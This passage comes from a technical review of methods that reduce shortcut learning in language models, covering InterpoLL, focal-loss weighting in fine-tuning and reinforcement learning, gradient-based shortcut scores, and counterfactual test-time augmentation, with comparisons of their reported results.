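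One possible explanation is that a model needs to detect the cue to correct for it. If BERT learns to require more evidence for "entailment" whenever the sentences share all their words, it has to represent the overlap clearly. This would fit the shift in answers on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov say that accessible cues are not necessarily bad, since some, such as negation, matter to the meaning of a sentence. But they also probed for nine general sentence properties, such as tense and subject number, and found little difference between debiased and standard models. So there is little evidence that the debiased models had learned richer features to replace the shortcut.

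Korakakis and colleagues repeated the overlap probe in 2025 and found the same pattern for most methods. Compression was 2.9 with standard training, 3.5 with minimax training, and 3.9 with both product of experts and Just Train Twice. Orgad and Belinkov, however, report that their version of debiased focal loss reduced the demographic information in the representation.

The method that Korakakis and colleagues propose, InterpoLL, tries to change the representation directly. A small BERT model sorts the training examples by whether it gets them right. Whenever the main model trains on one that the small model got right, InterpoLL mixes in the representation of a randomly chosen example with the same label that the small model got wrong:

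$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

InterpoLL gives an entailed pair with high overlap some features from an entailed pair that lacks it, and every example keeps its normal weight. HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while minimax training reached 72.4% in the same comparison. MultiNLI accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on FEVER's symmetric set rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. Compression was 2.7, within the noise of standard training's 2.9, so InterpoLL does not seem to make the cue more accessible or clearly remove it.

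One supporting experiment is hard to believe. With 5% of the training labels wrong, standard BERT reportedly fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MultiNLI, not far above guessing. Networks usually tolerate much more noise, so InterpoLL's 64.8% in the same test is weak evidence of robustness to label errors.

### Focal weights in language-model training

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a focal weight can apply to each token. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) classifies focal loss as "prior-averse" because it moves gradient towards tokens to which the pretrained model gives low probability. When the pretrained model is already good and the new data may be noisy, it can be better to give more weight to tokens the model already gives high probability. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) describes DFT, a method that does this.

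Focal loss is best suited to data in which easy tokens far outnumber the rest, as background regions do in object detection. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) uses it with $\gamma = 2$ to train a translator for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language, because common words such as articles and pronouns were outweighing rare suffixes in training. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes another approach in this field, which uses a second model as a reference to score tokens and trains only on the most useful ones.

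In reinforcement learning, the weights apply to whole problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the successful attempts. *F-GRPO* (2026) multiplies each problem's update by $(1-\hat\mu)^\gamma$, where $\hat\mu$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. With $\gamma = 1$, a problem solved in 14 of 16 attempts keeps an eighth of its update. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a similar weight another way. A basic method gives a problem with success rate $\rho$ an effective weight of $\rho(1-\rho)$, which favours problems of medium difficulty. Dividing this weight by $\rho$ leaves $1-\rho$, a focal factor with $\gamma = 1$. These methods aim to make learning faster or broader, and their weights do not distinguish a problem solved by reasoning from one solved by a shortcut.

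Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, do try to make that distinction, using gradients instead of a second model. They compute the cosine similarity $A$ between an example's gradient and the average gradient on a validation set, and the share $R$ of the example's gradient that comes from its final answer and not its reasoning steps. The shortcut score and the weight are

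$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3-A) + \max(0,\ R-0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example with $A = -0.2$ and $R = 0.8$ has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.09. A further step, gradient surgery, removes parts of the gradients of high-scoring examples, which changes the direction of those gradients as well as their length.

They tested this on three artificial tasks with a very small language model with 3.2 million parameters. In the arithmetic task, the model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. The table gives average accuracy on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

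| Training method | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.4% |
| Focal loss | 18.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 19.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 19.4% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 36.0% |
| Shortcut-score weights only | 40.1% |
| Shortcut-score weights and gradient surgery | 87.9% |

Focal loss and two of the best-known second-model methods made no difference here, but they probably could not have succeeded on this test. Cao and colleagues say that 70% of the training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule. If all the labels were correct, the training set would contain hundreds of counterexamples to a very simple shortcut, yet standard training got only 3.2% of the arithmetic counterexamples right. More likely, the shortcut rule determined the labels of the 70%, so most training examples on which the two rules disagree have the wrong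 label. The correctly labelled minority then has high loss, but nothing in the training set shows that the minority is right. The validation set does, because it follows only the true rule. The successful method therefore has the same advantage as Ren and colleagues' method, which is access to correctly labelled examples.

When the shortcut is known, the model may not need retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit the cue in each input and average the model's predictions over the edited versions. In one test, language models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct after being fine-tuned on data in which the user's stated opinion was a strong cue. When the researchers reversed the relation between opinion and correctness, the models' average AUC was 0.06, far worse than guessing.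 Averaging over versions with different opinions raised it to 0.73, slightly above the 0.69 of models fine-tuned on balanced data. A cue is easy to edit when it is a sentence at the end of the prompt, but one like word overlap is much harder to change without also changing the right answer.
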